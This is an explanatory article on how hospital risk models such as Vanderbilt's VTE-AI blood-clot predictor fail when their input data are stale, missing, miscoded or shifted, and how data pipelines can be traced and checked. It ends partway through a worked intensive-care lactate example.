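# When hospital risk models fail on old, missing or unfamiliar patient data, and how to detect and repair it

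## What a hospital risk model reads and how its score can be wrong

A hospital risk model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a bad event, such as a blood clot, sepsis or kidney failure, within a stated time. The data come from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital record of the patient, which holds diagnosis codes, measurements, orders and free-text notes. With older risk scores, a doctor or nurse had to add up points on a form. Many newer models run in the background, where they collect the inputs, compute the probability and prompt a clinician if it is high enough.

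Automation saves work, but it removes the person who might have noticed that the blood test was four days old or that nobody had asked about allergies. The formula returns a number even when its inputs are bad, and that number looks the same as one computed from good inputs.

VTE-AI, a model from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, is a useful example for examining these problems. It estimates the risk that an adult inpatient will develop a venous thromboembolism (VTE) before going home. A VTE is a blood clot in a deep vein, or one that has travelled to the lungs. Surgery, immobility and indwelling catheters raise the risk in hospital. Low-dose anticoagulant drugs such as heparin lower it, and doctors call this preventive treatment prophylaxis. Anticoagulants can also cause bleeding, so a hospital wants to give them only to patients who are likely to develop a clot.

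### From inputs to a probability

In *A real-time prognostic model for venous thromboembolic events among hospitalized adults*, Tillman, Domenico and colleagues (2024) built VTE-AI from 132,330 Vanderbilt admissions between 2018 and 2020. Clots developed in 1,187 of these admissions, or 9.0 per 1,000. The team narrowed 82 candidate inputs to 25 variables with LASSO, a method that shrinks the weights of uninformative inputs to zero. The 25 variables are the placement of a central line (a catheter in a large vein), the type of admission (counted as four variables, one for each comparison between types), fifteen groups of diagnosis codes such as pneumonia and cardiac arrhythmia, the heart rate, and four blood tests: C-reactive protein, urea nitrogen, sodium and chloride. The inputs don't include medication orders, so they don't show whether a patient is already receiving heparin.

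Despite its name, VTE-AI is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It works with odds. If *p* is the probability of a clot, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the model adds up weighted inputs to get the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₅x₂₅

Each x is an input and each b is a weight estimated from past patients. The software converts the log-odds to a probability with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so papers usually report each weight as an odds ratio, the factor by which an input multiplies the odds. In VTE-AI, the odds ratio is 3.13 for a central line, the largest effect in the model, and 2.0 for pneumonia.

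Suppose a hypothetical patient's risk is 1% based on inputs other than a central line and pneumonia. The odds are 1/99, and the log-odds are −4.60. A central line adds 1.14, the logarithm of 3.13, which raises the log-odds to −3.45 and the probability to 3.1%. Pneumonia adds another 0.69, which raises the probability to 5.9%. If the record includes the pneumonia but omits the central line, the same patient scores 2.0%.

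These weights describe association, not cause. Ko, French and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism*, point out that the five strongest predictors are all general markers of severe illness. They also found that, on the same admissions, random forests, gradient boosting, a neural network and an average of all the models ranked later patients about as well as logistic regression. Logistic regression is also more practical, since Vanderbilt can run it inside its EHR as a plain formula. A hospital that distrusts its scores is therefore unlikely to fix them by buying a more complex algorithm, at least for blood clots.

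### Ranking and calibration

A risk model should meet two separate requirements: it should score patients who will have the event higher than patients who will not, and its predicted probabilities should match observed event rates. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, also called the C statistic, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The agreement between predicted probabilities and observed event rates is called calibration. One simple check of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events that occurred divided by the number predicted.

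A model can rank patients perfectly by risk and still give badly wrong probabilities. Suppose two of ten patients develop a clot, and a hospital has two versions of a model. The second version gives each patient exactly a tenth of the probability that the first gives, so both rank the patients in the same order.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 (clot) | 60% | 6% |
| Patient 2 (clot) | 50% | 5% |
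| Patients 3 to 10 (no clot) | 30% each | 3% each |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clots predicted | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.57 | 5.7 |
| Patients above a 20% threshold | 10 | 0 |

Both versions rank the two clot patients highest, so each has a perfect AUROC. But version A predicts too many clots, and version B predicts far too few. With a threshold of 20%, version A would trigger a prompt for every patient and version B for none. These errors don't affect the AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores.

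VTE-AI had an AUROC of 0.891 on the admissions Tillman and colleagues used to build it, and 0.897 on 62,546 later admissions, from January 2021 to June 2022. When Vanderbilt University Medical Center announced a trial of the model, it said the model ranked patients correctly 89% of the time. This means that when one patient with a clot is compared with one without, the model gives the patient with the clot the higher score about 89% of the time, not that 89% of patients with high scores develop clots.

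The team measured calibration with the integrated calibration index, which is roughly the average gap between predicted and observed probability. The gap was 0.001 in the original admissions and 0.003 in the later ones. Clots are rare, with an average risk of 1.4% in the later period, so a gap of 0.3 percentage points is about a fifth of the average risk.

Ko and colleagues give two more informative numbers, obtained by fitting the observed outcomes against the predicted log-odds. The calibration intercept is above zero when the model's probabilities are too low overall and below zero when they are too high. The calibration slope is below 1 when the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Their logistic regression, a model related to VTE-AI that uses all 82 candidate inputs, had an intercept of 0.201 and a slope of 0.983 in the later admissions. With those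 values, a predicted risk of 2% corresponds to an actual risk of about 2.6%. This mild error matters mainly for patients near the software's threshold for prompting a doctor.

### The alert threshold and the VTE-AI trial

That point is the alert threshold, the predicted risk above which a prompt appears. Lowering it reduces missed events but increases false alarms. Ko and colleagues looked at a threshold of 2%, which they call arbitrary but clinically meaningful. Their regression put 6,508 of the 62,546 later admissions above it, about one in ten. That group contained 69% of the clots, so the model missed nearly a third. Only 9% of the patients above the threshold developed a clot. A model can have an AUROC near 0.9 and still produce these results when only about one patient in seventy develops a clot.

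The randomized trial of VTE-AI uses a higher threshold, 3.6%. Walsh, Long and colleagues (2025), who describe the trial's design in *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism*, chose it because it gave the best F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of clots that the model catches and the share of its alarms that are right. The F1 score doesn't account for how much worse a missed clot is than an unnecessary alert.

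The trial covers Vanderbilt's main hospital in urban Nashville and three affiliated hospitals that serve rural communities. From the second day of the stay, the software prompts the clinician if the score is above 3.6%, no drug to prevent clots is on order, and the record shows no contraindication (a reason the drug would be unsafe for the patient). The prompt returns daily until the clinician orders the drug, documents a lasting contraindication or resolves the prompt in another way. Half of the eligible admissions get these prompts and half get standard care. The main outcome is a clot acquired in hospital, and the team will also count bleeding events.

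Walsh and colleagues hope to halve the clot rate in this group, from 4.3% to 2.2%, and calculate that they need 2,236 admissions to detect that drop. From past records, they estimated 150 to 230 eligible admissions a month, or 1,800 to 2,760 over the planned twelve months. The low end of that range is fewer than the trial needs.

The trial was recruiting as of February 2026, when its registration was updated, according to a copy on Syfrah, a website that reproduces clinical trial registrations. The first patient enrolled on 17 December 2025, later than the October start in the protocol. Enrolment was due to end on 16 December 2026 and the whole study on 31 March 2027. On that schedule the trial is still enrolling in October 2026, and Vanderbilt expects results in 2027. The registration gives the alert threshold as 5%, but the published protocol gives 3.6%. The software would flag different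 patients at each threshold, so the results will have to state which one it used.

### The CLOT trial

Vanderbilt has already run one such experiment in children, the Children's Likelihood of Thrombosis (CLOT) trial, and it did not prevent clots. Walker, French and colleagues (2023) report the trial, which ran from November 2020 to January 2022, in *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children*. A different logistic model scored every child at admission and daily afterwards. If a child in the intervention group reached a predicted risk of 2.5%, a hematologist read the chart and, if it seemed right, advised the treating team to start prophylaxis. The trial involved a hematologist because pediatricians had told the researchers that they would not act on an automatic alert without a hematologist's opinion, according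 to the protocol, *Use of a real-time risk-prediction model to identify pediatric patients at risk*.

The score still predicted clots well in the control group, with an AUROC of 0.799, and 86% of the control patients who developed a clot had reached the 2.5% threshold. But the intervention showed no sign of a benefit. Clots developed in 77 of 8,717 admissions in the intervention group and 58 of 8,710 in the control group. The intervention group had 2.2 more per 1,000 admissions (95% confidence interval, 0.4 fewer to 4.8 more), a difference that could be due to chance.

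Walker and colleagues mainly blame the treating teams' reluctance to give prophylaxis. The hematologists recommended it for 287 patients, and the teams started it in 74 (26%). Some teams said the child was about to go home or the central line would soon come out. Many feared bleeding, although the treated patients had only three minor bleeds. The researchers also suspect that the doses may have been too low.

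The trial seems to have missed more chances to prevent clots before the hematologists recommended treatment than after. In the intervention group, 974 admissions crossed the threshold, but the hematologists worked only on weekdays and reviewed 490. They ruled out 203 of those for reasons such as extreme prematurity or upcoming surgery, and recommended treatment for the other 287. Of the 71 clots among high-scoring patients in this group, only 16 occurred in those 287, and 9 of the 16 were in patients whose teams had declined treatment. Even if every team had accepted and the drug had always worked, the group would still have had 61 clots, three more than the control group.

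The adult trial removes some of these obstacles because its prompt goes straight to the ordering clinician, including at weekends. But how often clinicians act on the prompts still limits what the trial can achieve. Even if prophylaxis prevented every clot, they would have to act on about half of the prompts to halve the clot rate.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Ko and colleagues cite evidence that making the Padua score compulsory did not reduce clots, even though prophylaxis increased. The Padua score is a points system for clot risk that Vanderbilt doctors now fill in by hand. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* (2026) reports a better result. In 11 hospitals, a general deterioration score triggered rapid-response teams directly, and mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule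 out other improvements over the same period, but it fits the idea that a score helps more when a defined team has to respond to it.

### Four faults in what the model reads

The score in CLOT worked, but most of the chances to help patients were lost at later steps. A model can also fail earlier, because of problems with its input data.

The simplest fault is a stale value, a measurement that the model still uses although the patient's condition may have changed since it was taken. VTE-AI multiplies the odds of a clot by 1.07 for every 10 extra heartbeats a minute. If the record still shows a heart rate of 80 from the emergency department and the true rate is now 120, the odds come out too low by a factor of 1.31. A patient who should score 4.5% then scores 3.5% and triggers no prompt. Tillman and colleagues fitted the weights to the earliest values of each admission, but the trial's software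 recalculates the score during the stay, so even a fresh value on day five is not quite the kind of data used to fit the model.

When a field has no measurement, a program can detect the blank, and its designers must decide what value to put there. VTE-AI uses the median value among its original patients.

A fact that nobody recorded is harder to catch. Tillman and colleagues list how many patients had an unknown heart rate or sodium, but they give no such count for pneumonia or cardiac arrhythmia, because the model checks for a diagnosis code and treats a missing code as a no. It therefore treats a patient whose pneumonia has not yet been coded the same as a patient without pneumonia. The invented patient above, who scored 2.0% instead of 5.9% because a central line was not recorded, is an example. Missing records can also make the prompt wrong when the score is right, because the trial's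 check for contraindications finds only those that someone has documented.

Finally, a score can be wrong even when every input is current, present and correct, because the patient may differ from those the model was trained on. VTE-AI was trained at a single large referral hospital that is also the region's top-level trauma center. Even there, it ranked risk less accurately among patients with metastatic cancer (AUROC 0.788) than among the rest (0.901). It may perform differently again at the three rural-serving hospitals in the trial. In *Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults*, Domenico, Tillman and colleagues (2025) plan to test a refined version of the model on patients from Vanderbilt's regional hospitals and Duke University's medical center.

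### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when the patients or data as a whole, not just one patient, come to differ from the training data. It takes three forms. The inputs can change, as when a hospital starts to admit more trauma cases. The event rate can change, as when clots become more or less common. The relation between inputs and events can also change, so that the same heart rate and diagnoses carry a different risk than before.

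The first two appeared at Vanderbilt within a few years. Trauma admissions rose from 1.9% of all admissions in 2018–2020 to 7.5% in the later period, and clots rose from 9.0 to 13.8 per 1,000 admissions. Trauma patients clot far more often than others, but by a rough calculation from the tables of Tillman and colleagues, the changed mix of admissions accounts for little more than a quarter of the increase in clots. If each type of admission had kept its old clot rate, the new mix would have raised the overall rate to about 10.3 per 1,000. The rest of the increase came from higher rates among elective, emergency and transferred patients. The rate among trauma patients fell slightly, from 33 to 31 per 1,000. The elective, emergency and transferred patients may have been sicker in ways that the inputs capture, or the same inputs may have come to mean a higher risk. Totals by type of admission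 cannot separate the two explanations.

Throughout, the AUROC did not drop, but the average calibration gap tripled. This would be expected if most patients' risk rose together, because their order by risk would stay the same while the predicted probabilities became too low. Such miscalibration is also fairly easy to repair. Tillman and colleagues recalibrated the model, adjusting its output to the new outcomes without changing the relative weights of its inputs, and the gap shrank from 0.003 to 0.002.

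A change in the relation between patient data and outcomes can do more damage, and preventive treatment is an obvious cause. Domenico and colleagues note that it may reduce clots in high-risk patients and so alter both calibration and ranking. Some of the patients the original model learned from were already receiving such treatment, but its data didn't show which ones. A predicted risk of 5% therefore assumes Vanderbilt's treatment practices at the time. The more freely a hospital gives heparin, the fewer clots it will see at the same score.

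A successful alert has the same effect. It leads doctors to treat patients with high scores, so fewer of them develop clots and the model then seems to overestimate their risk. For this reason, Walker and colleagues measured their score's accuracy only in the control group, and Walsh and colleagues will check VTE-AI's accuracy among patients who get no prompts. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge in their protocol that risk models drift, but their trial will not diagnose or repair drift.

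## Trace every input from the ward to the model

A hospital team needs to know where each input comes from to tell whether its patients have changed or its data feed has broken. It is easiest to trace one value at a time. Suppose a patient is on the second day of a stay in a hospital that runs VTE-AI. A nurse draws blood for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Both findings should raise the patient's score, but they reach the model by different routes.

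### The blood test

The sample goes to the laboratory, where an analyser measures it and the laboratory's own computer system files the result. The tube may wait for transport, or the laboratory may reject it and produce no result. A filed result can still change. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) found that the name of a laboratory result at the University of Michigan's hospital can change when the first finding leads to further tests. The flag that marks a result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. A model that reads the flag instead of the number may treat an abnormal result as normal until the flag appears.

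An interface, a program that passes messages between two computer systems, then copies the result into the EHR. If the interface stalls, it delays every patient's data at the same time. Michigan's feed of admissions, discharges and transfers had a fault of this kind, which delayed some data between mid-December 2020 and February 2021. On 10 of the study's 356 days, the scoring program failed to run and patients got no scores.

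The EHR database stores the result under an item code, and one test often has several codes. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) uses intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which have separate codes for glucose from a finger stick, from serum and from whole blood. A query that lists only the serum code misses a new finger-stick result.

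For the refined version of VTE-AI, Domenico and colleagues dealt with this by defining each input as a list of standard codes, such as LOINC codes for laboratory tests and RxNorm codes for drugs. They then searched Vanderbilt's EHR for local codes missing from these lists, added them, and asked clinicians to confirm that each list captured the intended concept.

*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the remaining steps. An event such as a new laboratory result, or a timer that runs every 24 hours, starts a query. The query collects the patient's values, another program converts them to the format the model expects, and the model returns a probability to the EHR. With a daily timer, a result that arrives just after the query waits almost a day before it affects the probability.

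Unit errors also arise in the preparation step. Tillman and colleagues give C-reactive protein in milligrams per decilitre, with a median of 39.0 among the patients tested. That would be 390 milligrams per litre, a level that suggests severe infection and is hard to believe as a median. Judging by their size, the numbers are probably in milligrams per litre. The label does no harm at Vanderbilt if the live values use the same unit as the training data. But if another hospital, whose laboratory reports milligrams per litre, trusts the label and divides its results by ten, a patient with a true value of 100 enters the model as 10. VTE-AI multiplies the odds of a clot by 1.03 for every 10 units, so the odds come out too low by a factor of 1.3. A simple check for blanks or extreme values would miss the error, because the converted values are all present and plausible.

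### The diagnosis

The pneumonia diagnosis takes longer to reach the model. The doctor describes it in a progress note, which is free text that a query for structured fields cannot read. The doctor may also add it to the problem list, a coded list of the patient's current conditions, but perhaps not that day or at all. After the patient goes home, coding staff read the whole record and assign International Classification of Diseases (ICD) diagnosis codes, mainly so that the hospital can bill for the stay. At Vanderbilt they also decide whether certain conditions were present on arrival and ask the treating team about unclear diagnoses.

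The resulting code is often a poor guide to when the illness began. According to the journal version of *Challenges and Recommendations*, coders usually enter diagnoses after discharge and do not record when the doctor made them. Codes can also omit real conditions, overstate a condition's severity or name a disease the doctor considered and then ruled out. Coding habits also vary with the type of visit. An emergency visit may get a code only for the complaint that brought the patient in, while an inpatient stay gets codes for chronic diseases too.

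### Research data and live data

Most hospital risk models are built with data from a research database, a copy of the record that the hospital reorganises for analysis. At Michigan, data took between a day and a week to reach that database from the EHR. That is too slow for a daily score, so Ötles and colleagues built a second route, with new queries and tables that received drug, location and vital-sign data within eight hours. Eight hours is about one nursing shift, the longest that staff may take to record non-urgent information.

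The two routes can produce different data for the same patient on the same day. Sometimes the code differs. Michigan's EHR sent identical ward locations down both routes, but the two sets of programs transformed them differently. In other cases the record changes after the live query. A nurse who measures a heart rate at 8:00 and enters it at 11:00 can record the time as 8:00. The research database then shows an 8:00 value that no live query could have found until 11:00. Albu and colleagues call this a temporal leak, meaning that the training data contain something that was not yet in the system at the time of the prediction.

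Ötles and colleagues measured what such differences cost. Their model, a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, predicts which inpatients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and spreads in hospitals. They trained it on admissions from 2013 to 2017. From July 2020 to June 2021 they ran it daily on live data without showing the scores to clinicians. Afterwards they extracted the same patients' data again, this time from the research database, and scored them a second time. They also had research data for the same months of the previous year. This gave them three results:

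| Patients | Data route | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Research | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The top two rows differ only in the year, so the gap between them measures the effect of time. The bottom two rows cover the same patients, so the gap between them measures the effect of the data route. The total loss of AUROC is the sum of the two:

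total loss = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

Changes over the year slightly improved the ranking, but the live data route made it worse by 0.016. Neither that loss nor the total loss was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the total was −0.033 to 0.056, and only 188 patients in the live year caught the infection. The study also covers only one model in one hospital, and its comparison spans the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

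The Brier score leads to the opposite conclusion. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so lower is better. It worsened by 0.023 with time and by only 0.003 with the data route. This is weak evidence about a model like VTE-AI, though. Only 0.7% of the patients caught the infection, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 0.7% would have a Brier score of about 0.007. Michigan's Brier scores were much higher because its model's outputs worked as a ranking and not as probabilities.

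The small average loss also hides large errors for some patients. The live and research scores had a correlation of 0.9, but for 46 admissions they differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 41 of those, the scoring program had failed to run on many days of the stay. About a fifth of the inputs differed between the two routes on more than 1% of patient-days.

To find which inputs mattered, the team replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the research version and recalculated the AUROC. They used the first half of the study, when the live AUROC was 0.769. Replacing the record of drugs that patients had received in the previous 90 days made the largest difference, raising the AUROC to 0.787. This was unexpected because a patient's history should be the same in both versions. But the live route had to combine research tables with newer live tables to build that history, and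 it relied on admission categories that staff could still change. Replacing the laboratory results made almost no difference, so a team that checks only its laboratory feed could miss the fault that reduces performance most.

Some of these faults can be repaired. Ötles and colleagues recommend running the same processing code on both routes. They also replaced drug orders, which doctors often cancel or change, with records of the doses nurses gave. For the other faults, they would like hospitals to keep a history of what the database contained at each moment, so that researchers can train a model on the record as it stood on the day of the prediction.

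### The codes that exist on hospital day 2

VTE-AI has the same weakness in its diagnosis codes. Tillman and colleagues took comorbidities from billing codes, which they write include "new diagnoses established during the encounter". These codes do not record when a diagnosis was made, so using the earliest data from each admission cannot exclude the later ones. This affects all fifteen of the model's diagnosis groups.

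The trial's prompts start on hospital day 2, long before the coders have finished. Walsh and colleagues list diagnostic codes among the data the software will use and describe all the inputs as available in real time. The protocol doesn't state which codes are present by day 2 or whether the software also reads the problem list, so what follows about the live score is inference.

Codes for long-standing conditions should be available if the patient has been in the hospital before, but many have not. The 132,330 training admissions came from 89,311 people, so about two-thirds were the person's first at Vanderbilt in those three years. Some of these patients would have had codes from clinic visits or earlier years. A condition that brought the patient in, such as pneumonia, may appear as an admission diagnosis or on the problem list, but its final billing code cannot exist yet. A pneumonia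 or kidney injury that begins on day 6 cannot appear in any form.

Missing codes could greatly lower a patient's score. Suppose a patient's complete record includes pneumonia, hypoxemia (low blood oxygen) and a fluid or electrolyte disorder, and produces a predicted risk of 10%. Together these three codes multiply the odds by 2.0 × 1.86 × 2.47, or about 9.2. If none of them is in the live record on day 2, the score is 1.2%, well under the trial's threshold of 3.6%, and the doctor gets no prompt.

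Late codes may also have made the model look more accurate than it is. Hypoxemia appears in 44% of the admissions with a clot and 9% of those without, and pleural disease (disease of the lining around the lungs) in 25% and 4%. A clot in the lungs can cause both, so some of these codes may record its consequences, which a model cannot use to predict it. The good results on later admissions don't rule this out, because those admissions came from the same research database and had equally complete codes. The comparison by Ko and colleagues doesn't rule it out either, because they chose candidate inputs for availability in real time but tested the models on retrospective data.

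The problem is common. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, report that 40.2% of published models for outcomes in the same admission used ICD codes as inputs. The models they trained to predict death in hospital from such codes were highly accurate, but the most important codes included brain death and palliative care, which come too late to be useful for prediction. VTE-AI's codes are less extreme, and it also uses measurements that exist early, so its loss is likely to be smaller, though nobody has published a figure.

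Vanderbilt could measure the problem without waiting for the trial. The team would take a sample of discharged patients, look up when each diagnosis first appeared in the live record, recompute the score as it would have been on the morning of day 2, and compare it with the score from the complete record. If the gap is large, one remedy is to use only diagnoses from earlier stays, as the Michigan model does. Another is to replace a code with a live measurement, such as oxygen saturation for hypoxemia. Either change requires refitting the weights. The design of the refined VTE-AI will not remove the problem, because Domenico and colleagues still list conditions diagnosed during the stay among its candidate inputs.

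### A new record system

A working route from ward to model can break in a day when a hospital replaces its software. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess switched its intensive-care record system from CareVue to MetaVision, which gave every measurement a new item code. The code for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045. The hospital's records are public in the MIMIC-III research database, but without true dates, so most researchers who used them could not test a model across the change.

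Nestor and colleagues got permission to use the year of each admission. They used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care or stay longer than three days. For each year from 2003 on, they trained the models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. With the raw item codes, the AUROC of a random forest fell by as much as 0.29 for death and 0.10 for a long stay, because the model had been trained on inputs it no longer received.

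The team then asked experts to group the 181 raw codes into 68 clinical concepts, convert the units and average the values, so that both heart-rate codes fed one input. The largest drops shrank to 0.06 and 0.03. Most models that used the raw codes recovered slowly even with annual retraining. The exception, a neural network designed to handle missing values, still needed about two years of new data. Grouping the codes automatically by their text descriptions helped only some models. A hospital that plans to change its record system should therefore map the old codes to the new ones by hand before the switch, rather than rely on retraining afterwards.

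Few models face such a test before use. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) found that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning in health evaluated models over time. They also note that MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, leaves out the CareVue records, so nobody can use it to repeat the test. Tillman and colleagues used data starting in 2018 because Vanderbilt had introduced its current EHR in late 2017. This gave them consistent records, but VTE-AI has therefore never been through a change of system.

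### New diagnosis codes

Coding rules can change while the software stays the same. American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the ICD in October 2015, and nearly every diagnosis got a new code. The news outlet STAT and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology investigated the effect on sepsis models. For *AI Gone Astray*, the technical supplement to that investigation, Yang, Karstens and colleagues could not obtain the commercial models of Epic, which makes EHR software, or Dascena, which develops sepsis software, so they built their own from the inputs the two companies had disclosed. The results therefore do not measure the companies' products.

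They trained the models on Boston intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on later years. A neural network with Epic's inputs had an AUROC of 0.729 at first, 0.578 in 2014–2016 and 0.525 in 2017–2019, which is little better than chance. The team then removed the nine conditions that depended on ICD codes, such as diabetes and heart failure, and retrained the network. Its AUROC now fell only from 0.716 to 0.671. The AUROC of a network that used Dascena's inputs (six vital signs and age) fell from 0.723 to 0.707.

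Yang and colleagues conclude that the change of codes was a major cause of the decline and that the codes had added nothing to overall accuracy. Their results support this for the neural network but not for logistic regression, the method that VTE-AI uses. The AUROC of their logistic regression fell by 0.08 whether or not it used the codes. When they mixed all the years, its AUROC was higher with the codes (0.724) than without (0.669). Removing diagnosis codes can therefore reduce accuracy, and it may not prevent a decline that has other causes.

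Smaller changes in coding happen more often than a new revision. A new disease gets a new code, as COVID-19 did in 2020, or a hospital changes its coding policy. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that calibration shifted in models for delirium and sepsis, whose outcomes were taken from discharge codes. It suggests that policy changes affect such codes more than they affect definitions based on laboratory values. Tillman and colleagues warn that coding practices also differ between hospitals, which matters for a model that moves from Nashville to three smaller hospitals. A laboratory can also change its method for a test but keep the same item code, so a list of codes will not reveal the change.

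### An input inventory

Tracing should produce a table with one row for each input and a named owner for each row. The owner's main duty is to tell the model team before a code, unit, form or interface changes. The table should include the time of the event, which gives the value's age, and the time the value became available to the query, which shows whether the model could have used it. To fill in the delay between these times, the team can calculate it for a month of live records, then write down the median and the delay that only one value in twenty exceeds.

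The template below fits a model with VTE-AI's inputs, but it is not Vanderbilt's own inventory. "Measure" marks a delay that each hospital has to find in its own records.

| Input | Source | Unit or allowed values | Time stamps | Usual delay | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-reactive protein | Laboratory system, through the results interface; list every item code | mg/L or mg/dL, whichever the training data used | Sample drawn; result available | Measure | Laboratory systems manager |
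| Sodium, chloride, urea nitrogen | As above, plus any bedside analysers | mEq/L for sodium and chloride; mg/dL for urea nitrogen | Sample drawn; result available | Measure | Laboratory systems manager |
| Heart rate | Bedside monitor or nurse's entry | Beats per minute | Measured; entered | Measure; up to 8 hours at Michigan | Nursing informatics lead |
| Central line | Procedure record or nursing record of lines | Yes or no | Inserted; removed; entered | Measure | Nursing informatics lead |
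| Type of admission | Feed of admissions, discharges and transfers | Elective, emergency, trauma, transfer, unknown | Admitted; category last changed | Measure, including days when the feed failed | Admissions manager |
| Diagnoses from earlier stays | Billing codes | ICD-10 codes in each group, with the version of the list | Earlier discharge; code entered | Most changes at Michigan came within 30 days of discharge | Coding manager |
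| Diagnoses from this stay | Problem list or admission diagnosis, not the final bill | As above | Diagnosed, if known; entered | Measure; the final billing code usually comes after discharge | Lead physician for the model |

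## Set a limit on the age of laboratory values

The time stamps in the inventory show how old each result is when the model uses it. The team still has to set a maximum age and decide what the software should do with older results.

Risk models recalculate more often than staff repeat tests, so the software usually carries the last result forward, using it until a new one arrives. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical example, VC-MAES, a commercial system from the Korean company AITRICS that predicts deterioration on general wards six hours ahead. VC-MAES carries forward the last result of every test, and the paper mentions no age limit. The paper, three of whose authors work for AITRICS, justifies this by assuming that patients stay fairly stable between measurements, but the system is meant to detect the patients who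 don't stay stable.

### Two ways an old result misleads

The simpler problem is that the old value no longer describes the patient, as in the earlier example, where an old heart rate kept a VTE-AI score below the alert threshold. None of VTE-AI's 25 variables is the age of a result, so a heart rate of 80 counts the same after three days as after three hours, and the error doesn't grow merely because time passes.

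Other models do use the time of the test, which creates a less obvious problem because staff test the patients they are worried about. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anesthesia and found that those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients. A model trained on such records can learn that a recent test means higher risk and a long gap means lower risk. This is true on average, but a long gap means only that nobody saw a reason to repeat the test, so the model will also miss any problem the staff have overlooked.

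### Test timing as a sign of clinical concern

The timing of a laboratory test can predict an outcome better than its result. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive three years later. For each type of test, it compared the result with the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test). The result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race for 174 types of test. Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of these (68%).

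Doctors rarely order a white blood cell count in the middle of the night, for example, unless a patient is ill. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with a low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 pm. Similarly, only 78.9% of patients survived if they had a normal count less than a day after an earlier test.

All four of VTE-AI's blood tests are among the tests whose timing predicted survival better than their values did. For lactate, which matters most in the next example, the value predicted survival better than the timing did, although the two together did best.

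These comparisons exaggerate what timing would add to a hospital model. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models and mixed outpatients with inpatients, so a test at 4 am was partly a sign that the patient was in hospital. When they controlled for this, the link between the hour and survival weakened but did not disappear.

### Old lactate results in Bern

BEACON, a warning system in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern in Switzerland, gives the clearest evidence of harm from old results. Every five minutes it estimates a patient's risk of circulatory failure in the next eight hours, and it separately predicts respiratory failure. A patient meets its definition of circulatory failure if their lactate is above 2 mmol/L and they either have a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg or lower or are receiving drugs to support the circulation. Lactate builds up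 when tissues get too little oxygen.

*Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019) describes the model on which BEACON's circulatory part is based. Carrying values forward hides when staff took the measurements, so for each vital sign and laboratory test, the team also gave the model the time since the last real measurement and how often staff had measured it during the stay. For one test of blood clotting, these timing inputs ranked above the result.

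In *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Noori, Boussina and colleagues recorded every BEACON prediction for 212 admissions over 114 days, together with the age of each laboratory result. In the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, when the predicted risk should have been high, it averaged 0.18 if the last lactate result was less than 2 hours old, but only 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily take the lower score as a sign that the patient was doing well.

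The age of the lactate may not explain the whole drop. The figures come from 72 patients and compare different moments in different patients. A patient who had gone 22 hours without a test may also have had better vital signs by then. A hospital can isolate the effect in its own model by rerunning it on a stored set of inputs with only the age of the lactate changed, from 20 hours to 1.

### A patient whose normal lactate is 20 hours old

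Suppose a man is in intensive care after emergency bowel surgery. His lactate was normal at noon on Monday, and nobody has repeated the test.

| Time | Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | True lactate (mmol/L) | Lactate in the model (mmol/L) | Age of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, noon | 80 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 hours |
| Monday, 8 pm | 78 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8 hours |
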